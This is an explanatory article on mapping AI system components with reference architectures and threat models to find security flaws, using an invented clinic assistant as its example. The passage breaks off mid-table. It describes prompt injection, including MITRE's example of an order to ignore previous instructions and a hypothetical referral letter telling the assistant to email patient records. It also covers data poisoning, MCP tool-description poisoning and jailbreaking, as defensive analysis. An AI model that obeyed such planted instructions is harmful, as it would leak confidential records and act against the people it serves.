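# Using Reference Architectures to Locate Security Vulnerabilities in the Components of AI Systems

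## AI systems, their components and reference architectures

An AI system is one or more AI models together with the data, software, hardware and interfaces needed to build and run them. Attackers can target any of these parts. A reference architecture is a general map of the parts that a class of systems shares and how those parts connect. Security analysts fit this map to a specific system, search each part for flaws, and record where each flaw is so that the right people can fix it.

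### Models and systems

The model is the part of an AI system that training produces. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of its Secure AI Framework, describes a model as code paired with weights. The code defines the model's structure, and the weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A model does nothing on its own, so someone has to store it, load it onto a machine, feed it input and use the output.

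European law distinguishes models from systems in about the same way. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own; they need further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission therefore expects that an AI agent will typically count as a system, since it will usually have an interface. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, such laws are meant to give model providers and system providers different obligations, so the boundary between a model and a system can matter a great deal.

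The distinction matters for security because the model is a small part of what a team has to defend. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues reported from their experience at Google that only a small fraction of a working machine-learning system is machine-learning code. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Lines of configuration can also outnumber lines of ordinary code, and each is a chance for a mistake. The 5% is a rule of thumb from experienced engineers, not a count, and their concern was maintenance, not attack. The paper also predates the practice of downloading a finished language model and building around it, which probably makes the share smaller still because such teams write hardly any learning code.

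### An invented example: the clinic's assistant

A hypothetical clinic gives its staff an assistant that answers questions, looks things up in patient records and sends messages. The assistant has ten components, all of them ordinary.

1. The web front end is the page where staff log in, type requests and read answers.
2. The orchestrator is the program in the middle. It assembles the prompt (all the text that goes to the model), calls the model and passes the model's output to tools.
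3. The language model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights. The clinic downloaded it from a public hub, a central repository of models.
4. The fine-tuning data are old clinic letters. The clinic trained the downloaded model a little further on them so that its drafts would read like the clinic's own.
5. The inference server loads the model and runs it on each prompt.
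6. The document loader takes in guidelines, referral letters and attachments, many of them from outside the clinic, and cuts their text into passages.
7. The retrieval index stores those passages in a form that the orchestrator can search.
8. The patient-record interface lets the orchestrator read the clinic's records.
9. The message-sending tool sends texts and emails.
10. The logs keep the prompts, the outputs and the tool calls.

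A single request uses most of these components. For example, a receptionist asks the system to check whether a patient is due a blood test and to remind her if she is. The front end passes the request to the orchestrator, which searches the index for the clinic's guideline on blood tests and copies the relevant passages into the prompt. Engineers call this step retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It gives the model material that was not in its training data, such as a guideline that changed last week. The orchestrator then sends the prompt to the inference server.

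The patient's last test date is in neither the weights nor the index, so the model needs a tool, which is software that it can call to fetch data or to act. A language model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The orchestrator then runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. The patient-record interface and the message-sending tool both work this way. Google warns that each use of such a plugin may open a "transitive set of risks", because the plugin may draw on outside data or on another model.

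The fine-tuning letters changed the model's weights earlier, and the system does not use them while the receptionist waits. The clinic also took on more responsibility than it had to by running the model itself. Many organisations send their prompts to a remote model that another company stores and serves. Google advises organisations that store and serve a model in-house to consider the same storage and serving risks as a model's creator.

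### Components, layers and maps

A component is a part of an AI system with a distinct function and identifiable inputs and outputs. For example, the retrieval index takes in passages and search queries and returns matching passages. A layer is a group of components with a similar function. Google sorts its components into data, infrastructure, model and application layers. Here, the clinic's fine-tuning letters belong to the data layer, the inference server to the infrastructure layer, and the front end and orchestrator to the application layer. The retrieval index is harder to place because it holds data that the model reads while running, not data used to train it.

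Machine learning makes the boundaries between components less firm than this vocabulary suggests. Sculley and colleagues call one reason "Changing Anything Changes Everything", meaning that a change to one input of a model may shift the weights it puts on all the others. They also describe "undeclared consumers", which are other systems that use a model's output without any record of it. If the clinic's billing department began reading the assistant's logs without telling anyone, the list of ten components would not show it. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but tools for tracing dependencies on data were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote.

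The phrase "reference architecture" comes from general software and systems engineering, where people use it loosely. The US Department of Defense (DoD), in its *Reference Architecture Description* (2010), complained that the term had many meanings and defined it as an authoritative source of information that "guides and constrains the instantiations of multiple architectures and solutions". This definition suits people who build things to a standard. An analyst looking for flaws needs a reference architecture to be less authoritative and more complete, but can still apply it to a particular system by replacing its abstract elements with real physical ones.

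*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa et al., 2020) gives an example of this substitution. It applies its nine-component reference architecture to Google's translation model. "Raw data in the world" becomes, among other things, Wikipedia articles and news sites, and "inputs" becomes sentences in the source language. The result is a system architecture, a map of one system as its builders built it. The list of the clinic's ten components is the start of another system architecture, but it still lacks the arrows that connect the components.

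### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Security practitioners call a general type of flaw a weakness and a particular instance of it a vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of weaknesses. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Once a vulnerability in a particular product is public, it normally receives a number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme. The CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that this number lets different parties know they are discussing the same flaw.

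*CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used software package for building and running neural networks. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, an attacker could execute commands on a machine when PyTorch loaded a model file, even with the setting that restricts loading to weights. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The CVE number refers only to this flaw in these versions of PyTorch. The underlying weakness is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program rebuilds objects from a stream of bytes without making sure that the bytes are safe. Many products unrelated to AI share that weakness. If the clinic's inference server ran PyTorch 2.5.1, a malicious model file from the public hub could have given an attacker control of the server, and tests of the model's answers might not have revealed the problem.

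Some definitions of "vulnerability" are broader. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from the American standards institute's publications, and many include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. By those definitions, a clinic whose receptionists all share one password has a vulnerability, but it would not get a CVE number, so an analyst who searches only the public lists will miss it.

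### Prompt injection and data poisoning

Prompt injection is a common attack on AI systems in which text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes the underlying weakness: the model fails to distinguish outside data in a prompt from the developer's instructions because of how the product builds the prompt. MITRE classifies this as a type of command injection, a much older weakness in which a program lets outside input become part of a command.

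In a harmless example from MITRE, an application takes two CWE numbers from the user and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. After the second number, an attacker adds an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate's poem about parrots, and the chatbot returns the poem. This is easy to fix because a valid entry consists of "CWE-" and some digits, so the application can reject everything else. The clinic cannot fix its assistant this way because a referral letter is free text. A sentence in the letter that orders the assistant to email a patient's record to an outside address would pass through the loader and the index into the prompt along with the medical content.

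MITRE stresses that the harm a weakness causes depends on the system around the model. The same weakness may produce an offensive sentence in one product and let an attacker run code in another, where the output feeds a code interpreter. In the clinic, the patient-record interface and the message-sending tool turn a bad answer into a leaked record. Leaks of this type have happened in real products. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303, through which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects.

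Data poisoning is the alteration of training or retrieval data so that the system misbehaves. A machine-learning system learns from data, so an attacker who can manipulate that data in a coordinated way can compromise the whole system. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control, and to what extent. For the clinic, that means asking who can add to the folder of old letters. Training on poisoned data changes the model's weights, and deleting the bad letters afterwards does not restore them. A false dosage planted in the retrieval index affects the system only while it stays there. A planted document can combine poisoning and prompt injection if it contains both a false dosage and an instruction.

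### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling, the methodical review of a design for security problems, was splitting systems into parts and asking what can go wrong in each before the practice was applied to AI. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe decomposing the system into components, analysing each for its susceptibility to threats, mitigating those threats, and repeating the process until the remaining ones are tolerable.

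Hernan and colleagues represent the system with a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data that passes between them. They add dotted lines for trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different privileges or owners. They call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram, because trust is always for some purpose. The clinic may trust another hospital's letter as a statement about a patient, but it has no reason to trust the letter as an instruction to its software. A trust boundary therefore runs between the document loader and the hospitals that send the letters.

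The threats come from STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of its categories. Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder devised it at Microsoft, according to Wikipedia's article *STRIDE (security)*. Each category is the violation of a property a secure system should have. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the examples are from the clinic.

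| Category | Property at stake | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Making a false claim of identity | A stranger logs in to the front end with a nurse's password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data without authority | An outsider changes a dosage in the retrieval index |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | An employee sends an abusive message through the assistant, and the logs do not record who asked for it |
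| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Leaking sensitive data to people with no right to it | A contractor reads patients' details in the logs |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of very long prompts ties up the inference server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining privileges without authority | Text in a referral letter sets off a search of patient records |

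All six categories apply to processes, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. An analyst who treats the clinic's model file, fine-tuning letters, index and logs as data stores and the other six components as processes has 48 questions to ask before considering any data flows. Working through them is tedious, but it keeps the analysis from being limited to the threats the analyst happens to remember that day. Some threats fit two categories, and Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry about the terminology as long as someone records the threat.

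They are frank about a deeper limit. A team that has mitigated every threat to every component can argue that its system is secure but cannot prove it, because threats frequently appear only when someone joins systems together and breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The work on an AI system therefore has to include the joins, and it runs in this order:

1. Choose a map. Several organisations have published reference architectures for AI systems, and the maps differ in which components they include.
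2. Draw the particular system as it stands, with its data flows and trust boundaries.
3. Examine each component for the weaknesses that its type is prone to.
4. Assign each flaw to a component, so that somebody owns the repair. With the PyTorch flaw, for instance, the malicious file comes from the model hub but the faulty code is on the inference server.
5. Look between the components for cross-component weaknesses, which arise from the way that parts combine even though each may work as specified.
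6. Rank the findings and decide where to place controls, since no team can repair everything at once.
7. Argue for security in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that the system has a stated property.

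## Where reported vulnerabilities are found

Several research groups have counted publicly reported vulnerabilities in AI software and sorted them by component or type, which can help an analyst see which components are usually flawed. Most of the vulnerabilities they counted are ordinary programming mistakes in the software around the model. This does not mean the model is the safest part, because the counts also depend on where people look for flaws and which reports vendors accept.

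### The 529-vulnerability study

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied open-source software used to build and run systems around large language models (LLMs). They searched GitHub for terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and "RAG", and kept projects with more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), more than 30 issues and an update in the past year. After they excluded tutorials and books, 567 projects remained.

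The researchers then collected 4,157 vulnerability records from seven sources: MITRE's CVE list, GitHub's advisory database, four security companies, and huntr, a platform that pays bounties to people who find flaws in AI software. They dropped records from before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, along with duplicates and records about unrelated projects. Two researchers read the remaining 597, and the team kept the 529 that concerned LLM software and contained enough detail to analyse.

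The same two authors independently labelled each vulnerability with its root cause, the stage of the system's life that it affects, and several other attributes. On the first tenth of the records, their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they clarified the guidelines, agreement was 0.91 on another tenth and above 0.8 on the full set. High agreement does not show that the labels themselves are good, and the label "model layer" needs to be interpreted with some care.

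| Layer | Component | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Retrieval (RAG) frameworks | 2 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Data | Vector databases | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Data | Data pipelines | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Model | Logging and LLM operations | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Model | Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Model | Quantization (model compression) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Model | Inference | 1 | 7 | 7 |
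| Model | Serving | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Application | Applications and front ends | 21 | 210 | 10 |
| Application | Gateways to several models | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Application | Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Application | Plugins and tool calling | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| All | | 77 | 529 | 6.9 |

Wang and colleagues classified 7.2% of the vulnerabilities in the data layer, 42.7% in the model layer and 50.3% in the application layer. The application rows add up to 265, or 50.1%, but the text gives 266. The paper also lists 12 lifecycle stages in some places and 13 in another, and gives the initial number of projects as 567 on one page and 597 on the next. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason to give the decimals little weight.

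The 42.7% is the share of vulnerabilities in the study's model layer, which consists of software for training, compressing, monitoring and serving models. The table has no row for model weights, so the figure does not measure flaws in the models themselves. More than half of the layer's vulnerabilities, 124 of 226, are in logging and operations tools, which teams use to monitor a model's performance after release. In the clinic, flaws like these would be in the logs or the inference server. Google's scheme would put the inference server in the infrastructure layer, so a team using that scheme could report a much smaller share for "the model" from the same 529 records.

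The averages per project need similar caution. They cover only the 77 projects in the table, each of which has at least one recorded vulnerability. Across all 567 projects, the 529 vulnerabilities average a little under one each. Some averages also rest on very few projects. The 10.5 for retrieval frameworks comes from only two, and one active bounty hunter could have reported many of their vulnerabilities.

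### Conventional flaws and flaws specific to language models

Wang and colleagues classed 431 of the vulnerabilities (81.5%) as conventional, meaning they could occur in any software. The largest group is path traversal (121), in which an attacker manipulates a file name to reach a folder that should be off limits. If the clinic's document loader saved each attachment under the name the sender gave it, a sender could name an attachment so that it overwrote one of the clinic's own files. Another 91 are injection flaws such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run a script in someone else's browser. Faulty access control accounts for 76.

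The other 98 (18.5%) are specific to LLM systems, by the study's definition. Of these, 54 involve careless handling of model files, prompt templates or datasets, and 28 of those share the weakness behind the PyTorch flaw, deserialization of untrusted data while loading a model. Another 24 occur because a program trusts the model's output. One of these was in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data. The library executed Python code that the model had written, so an attacker with a suitable prompt could run commands on the server. Four more are in software for training a model on several machines.

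The remaining 16 flaws are in LLM operations platforms, and they show that the line between LLM-specific and traditional flaws is blurred. One of them let a user of Lunary, a monitoring tool, edit or delete prompts belonging to other organisations. A hospital booking system could have the same kind of flaw. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks in this group are traditional, but call them LLM-specific because they affect LLM workflows. A stricter definition would count only the 24 flaws of misplaced trust (4.5% of the total), in which an attacker steers what the model writes. A programmer could fix even these by changing the code that uses the output, without changing the model.

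### Known flaws on exposed services

To find out whether these vulnerabilities are present in running services, Wang and colleagues took the 233 that an attacker could exploit remotely, which affect 21 projects. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, to look for web pages with each project's identifying features. FOFA listed 353,211 addresses, of which 63,243 responded. The researchers worked out which version each service was running and compared it with the advisories. Based on their versions, 28,870 services (45.6%) had at least one known, remotely exploitable vulnerability. Three popular projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, made up 91.6% of the affected services.

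The 45.6% is a share of reachable installations, not of all LLM services, and it covers only 21 projects that the researchers picked because they had such vulnerabilities. The sample would exclude an assistant that runs only on a clinic's internal network. The researchers also note that matching version numbers can overcount or undercount vulnerable installations. Even so, tens of thousands of owners had apparently left a publicly documented flaw in place, a maintenance failure that can be explained without a new theory of AI security.

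### GitHub's security advisories

In a later study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used a different classification and reached a similar result about the code. They collected 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention LLM-related terms. The most common CWE labels were code injection (24 occurrences), command injection (22) and deserialization of untrusted data (22). They found no new class of implementation weakness.

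An advisory's CWE label describes the mistake in the code but not whether a model played any part in the attack. To find this out, Shifat and colleagues first checked what the affected packages do. They set aside 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with LLMs, drew 100 at random from the other 260, and labelled them using the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from the security organisation OWASP. Two people labelled each advisory, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.76. An advisory could have more than one label, so the numbers below add up to more than 100.

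| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more autonomy or permissions than is safe | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input manipulates the model's behaviour | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts resources or money | 17 |
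| Improper output handling | A program uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker manipulates training or embedding data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the stored form of retrieved text | 1 |

Thirty-seven of the advisories carried several labels because one attack can pass through several parts of a system. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction to fetch another patient's record (prompt injection). The clinic's orchestrator might then pass on the model's tool call without checking it (improper output handling), and the patient-record interface might open any record for anyone (excessive agency). The labels describe successive steps of the same attack, and blocking any step might stop it. Seven advisories carried exactly this combination of labels. Twelve carried both the supply chain and excessive agency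 labels.

The 44% for supply chain is less informative than it looks, because the category covers any flaw in a dependency and every package in GitHub's database could be somebody's dependency. Shifat and colleagues matched the category with 37 different CWE numbers, which suggests that it is very broad. With only 100 advisories, the gap between excessive agency and prompt injection could easily be due to chance.

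The annotators found prompt injection in 18 of 100 advisories, yet CWE-1427, MITRE's identifier for that weakness, is not among the ten most common labels in the full set of 295. Searching the advisories for that label would probably miss most of the relevant ones. The PyTorch flaw and an agent that runs a command because of instructions in a hostile letter can look much the same in a database of code defects.

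### Accounts from red teams

A red team attacks a product with its owner's permission to find problems before real attackers do. Red teams can examine closed products and private configurations, which the studies of open-source code could not. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. One was "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which small change to an input will most affect the output. Kumar and colleagues found that simpler attacks often suffice, partly because the model is only one component of a larger system and an attacker can target the other components.

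The abstract of a 2024 BlueHat India talk on the same work, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, is blunter. Although it says that prompt injection gets all the attention, it gives traditional security failures "top billing". One of its examples is a set of credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product.

The observation that attackers prefer simple methods is older than these products. Kumar and colleagues cite 2022 work by Apruzzese and others, who argued that researchers concentrated on sophisticated attacks while real attackers used methods that took much less effort. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, recounts one of their points, that there was no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Attackers outside the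 organisation rarely have the access to the model they would need to calculate gradients. However, a victim might never discover how an intruder got past the detector, so the absence of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

Red-team accounts also have a selection problem, because the company decides what the team will attack. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the 80 operations Microsoft's red team has run since 2021 covered apps and features (45%), models (24%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%). About three quarters of the products were therefore built around a model, which gave testers plenty of ordinary software to attack. The lessons, which Kumar and colleagues present as the judgement of experienced people, do not measure how often each component fails.

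### How a flaw gets into a database

A flaw appears in these counts only if someone looks for it and reports it, and usually only if a vendor agrees that it is a flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), an economic study of vulnerability records, notes that a vendor reserves a CVE number once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw. Vendors never accept or confirm many of the problems in AI systems.

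Bounties affect where people look for vulnerabilities. Of Wang and colleagues' 529 vulnerabilities, 348 came from huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI projects. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger share in LLM-related software packages, 148 of 180. That figure exaggerates huntr's role, because the researchers kept huntr's record whenever another source listed the same flaw. The two studies also share three authors and much of their method, so they are not independent. Still, bounties will attract people to the projects they cover, and a component that no bounty covers may have no reported vulnerabilities simply because nobody has had a reason to study it.

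Vendors influence the counts through their rules on what counts as a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reports. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms the figure was 68%, compared with 8% of model providers. Only 18% of all the vendors mentioned AI risks. When they did, they nearly always accepted reports that an outsider could read another customer's data or act without authorisation. They were less welcoming towards reports about the model's behaviour:

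- Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it.
- Harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 of 22.
- Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its built-in restrictions, was in scope in 3 of 11.
- Hallucination, the invention of false statements, was in scope in 1 of 7.

Vendors have reasons for not paying for reports of some model problems. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excludes problems that a researcher cannot consistently reproduce, and OpenAI mentions some that it cannot fix directly. These rules are sensible for deciding whom to pay, but they also keep a large part of what can go wrong with a model out of the records that researchers later count.

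*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes a weakness in how agents use tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools, and each tool comes with a description that the model reads. An attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in its description. Across 18 models, the attacks succeeded in 0.4% to 49.7% of tests, depending on the model. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about this and related problems to four organisations, which rejected all five.

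Each organisation thought that somebody else should deal with the problem. The maintainers of the MCP software kit expected the application to review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, replied that its library should pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, considered the tool's server a trusted part of the system, although deepset agreed to make its documentation clearer. Each answer is defensible on its own. But a rejected report normally produces no CVE number, so an attack that worked on one model about half the time may not appear in the next count of vulnerabilities.

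CVE records and GitHub advisories also work poorly for anything that, unlike PyTorch, has no numbered releases. A clinic's in-house orchestrator has no outside users to warn, and there is no patched release for a folder of poisoned letters or a tool whose administrator gave it too many permissions.

Estimates of the total therefore vary widely. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, mentions only two CVEs related to machine learning, citing sources from 2020 and 2023. That count is far too low for AI software, where Wang and colleagues found hundreds of flaws. It may be more accurate for flaws in models themselves.

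### Newer counts and the effect of searching harder

Wang and colleagues found four vulnerabilities in software for plugins and tool calling, the smallest number in their table. They first posted the study in February 2025, only three months after Anthropic released MCP. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 24 vulnerabilities in MCP software alone as of February 2026. The researchers had to check each record by hand or with a filter, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip design and in the Linux kernel. The two figures come from different searches, so they don't give a growth rate, but they show that a low count means little when a component is new.

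Researchers can also test live systems instead of relying on the databases. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports on MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Of the servers the researchers audited, 91.8% had no OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. They also found 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the machine with no access control. Some servers may be open on purpose, for instance to offer public data, but that does not justify letting strangers run commands. A missing login on one server would not normally receive a CVE number.

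The strongest evidence that the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people search comes from software in general. Researchers and companies reported 48,244 CVEs in 2025, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), so the AI-specific studies cover a tiny fraction of the records. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software flaws, reports that the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026. By October 2025, AI agents could discover, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. The review also found that severe bugs at least ten years old were being found several times more often than before. Better searching is the most likely explanation, since these bugs had existed for years.

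*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* explains that AI models find memory-safety flaws most easily, because a crash confirms the discovery with almost no extra work. Wang and colleagues' dataset includes an example in ggml, a library that runs language models, where a corrupt model file could cause a crash. When an assistant obeys a sentence in a referral letter, there is no comparable signal to confirm the flaw. Future counts may therefore contain many more flaws in the code that loads and runs models, even if that code is improving.

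Academic research is also uneven, so adding papers to the vulnerability records would not produce a balanced sample. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, found a fourteen-fold disparity between research on how agents take in information and research on how they act.

### Applying the counts to the clinic

The clinic can use these studies to decide what to do first. If its front end, inference server, retrieval index and logging software come from open-source projects, it should list their versions and compare them with the published advisories. This takes little effort, but the scan of exposed services suggests that many owners never do it. The list should include the logging software, even though it plays no part in producing an answer, because its category had the most recorded vulnerabilities per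 project.

A search that finds nothing is only useful for components that a database could cover. The clinic wrote its own orchestrator code, chose the permissions for its message-sending tool and assembled its own fine-tuning letters, so no advisory will cover mistakes in them. There may be a CVE for the code that loads the language model, but probably none for the model's tendency to follow instructions in a letter. The clinic has to examine these components itself, and the low published counts for agents and tools are not a reason to leave them until last. They can read and send patients' records, so a flaw there could do more damage than most of the 529.

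## Choosing a reference architecture

Before the clinic can examine its components, it needs a list of the kinds to look for. Some published reference architectures are for engineers who train models, and others are for companies that build products on somebody else's model, so a component may have its own layer in one architecture and be missing from another.

### The Berryville Institute's map

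McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published the oldest of these maps in 2020. It has nine components, connected by arrows that show the flow of information. Dataset assembly turns raw data from the world into datasets, which engineers divide into training, validation and test sets. A learning algorithm produces the model from the training set, and evaluation checks how well the model performs. Once the model is in use, an inference algorithm applies it to inputs to produce outputs.

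McGraw and colleagues assigned 78 risks to components on the map and suggested controls for each component. They reasoned that a risk to a generic machine-learning system will almost certainly apply to any specific one, so an engineer can start from their list. Several of the risks don't need an attacker, including looping, in which a model's outputs become its inputs. They repeat a rumour that this happened to Google Translate in its early days, when pages it had translated ended up in its training data. The clinic could cause the same problem by accidentally putting letters the assistant drafted into the folder for the next round of fine-tuning.

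Another risk in their top ten is the transfer learning attack, in which a team fine-tunes an already compromised base model and the bad behaviour carries over. This risk applies directly to the clinic because it downloaded its model from a public hub.

The map's last component is outputs. It has no component for a program that acts on those outputs or for a store of documents that the model reads while running. These omissions aren't surprising for 2020, and the institute issued a separate version for large language models in 2024.

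Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the 2020 map in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*. He called it an important step but found the list of risks hard to use. He could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", since insecure storage is one way to lose confidentiality. The list also mixes things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong, and the effects of those failures. Although the map has arrows, McGraw and colleagues did not analyse the data flows. Shostack thought that analysing them would have reduced the overlap between entries but made the list more repetitive.

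He concluded that the work is better viewed as "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", and that seems right. A team can keep STRIDE's six categories in mind during a meeting, but it would have to look up the 78 Berryville risks. The clinic would probably do better to review its design with STRIDE first and then read the Berryville entries on data and models to see what it missed.

### Google's SAIF map

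The SAIF map has twelve components, which Google defines roughly as follows.

| Group | Component | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | Databases, websites, sensors and other places that training data might come from |
| Data | Data filtering and processing | Cleaning and labelling data, removing duplicates, generating synthetic data |
| Data | Training data | The final selection that goes into training |
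| Infrastructure | Model frameworks and code | The code that defines a model, and the libraries that train and run it |
| Infrastructure | Training, tuning and evaluation | Teaching a model, adapting it to a task and testing it |
| Infrastructure | Data and model storage | Stores for training data and, separately, for the model |
| Infrastructure | Model serving | The systems that make a model available to applications |
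| Model | The model | Code and weights |
| Model | Input handling | Filters against malicious input |
| Model | Output handling | Filters against unwanted or dangerous output |
| Application | Application | The product or feature that uses the model |
| Application | Agent | A service, application or further model that the system calls for a specific task |

Google's *SAIF Map* explains that the top half of the drawing shows how a model reaches users through an application, and matters most to model consumers, who build products on a model. The bottom half shows how a model is made, and matters most to model creators. Google counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a creator, even if the model is only for their own use. Both halves therefore apply to the clinic, although its staff would probably describe themselves as users of somebody else's model.

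Google's *SAIF Risk Map* places fifteen risks on the components and marks where each one enters, where it shows up and where a team can counter it. Google also assigns each risk to creators, consumers or both. Both groups, for example, have to deal with model deployment tampering, which means unauthorised changes to the components that deploy a model. A company that rents its model can use these assignments to separate the risks it must handle itself from those it should ask its provider about.

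Input handling and output handling are defences, and a system may have neither. The clinic's list of ten components includes no filters. An analyst who drew only the existing components could easily overlook this, but Google's map would have two empty boxes that someone would have to explain.

In the table, "agent" means something the system calls, which most engineers would call a tool or plugin. But Google notes in its definition of "application" that people sometimes use "agent" for an application that can run tools on its user's behalf. The clinic's message-sending tool is an agent in the first sense, and the clinic's orchestrator is part of an agent in the second. If an analyst records a flaw in "the agent", the repair request could be for either the tool or the orchestrator.

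All three data components concern training, so the retrieval index has no place among the twelve. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the map, fills this gap. It divides a system that takes actions into four parts:

- Application and perception takes in the user's instructions along with other material, such as recently opened documents, and must keep the two apart.
- The reasoning core is one or more models that make a plan and choose which tools to call.
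- Orchestration covers the resources that the plan draws on, which are memory, tools, retrieved content and sometimes auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers.
- Response rendering formats the output for display. If it does not clean the text first, a malicious answer could run as a script in the user's browser.

Even with the extension, an analyst should read the entries together, because Google names data poisoning as the main risk to retrieved content but discusses prompt injection from outside material under the reasoning core. Someone who read only the entry on retrieved content might search the clinic's index for false dosages but not for hidden instructions.

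Google no longer maintains this work alone. The standards consortium OASIS Open announced in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) that Google had given the data behind SAIF to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with more than 40 partners. CoSAI keeps the resulting CoSAI Risk Map in a public software repository, where teams can follow its changes. Because CoSAI plans to keep expanding the map, the number of components may change from Google's twelve, and a team that uses the map should record the date and version.

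CoSAI (2026) has a special interest group for Google's map and has added the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP to its technical steering committee. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the main rival to Google's map, so the two may become more similar.

### MAESTRO

The alternative is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a February 2025 post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, as a method for systems that act with some autonomy. He argued that older methods leave out too much. STRIDE, for instance, has no categories for data poisoning or interactions between agents.

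That criticism is slightly unfair, since STRIDE's tampering category covers an outsider who alters training data. The criticism applies better to a referral letter that contains hidden instructions. The hospital was authorised to send the letter and nobody altered it in transit, so an analyst looking for unauthorised changes would find none.

Huang's map has seven layers, each with its own list of threats.

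| Layer | Contents | Some of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
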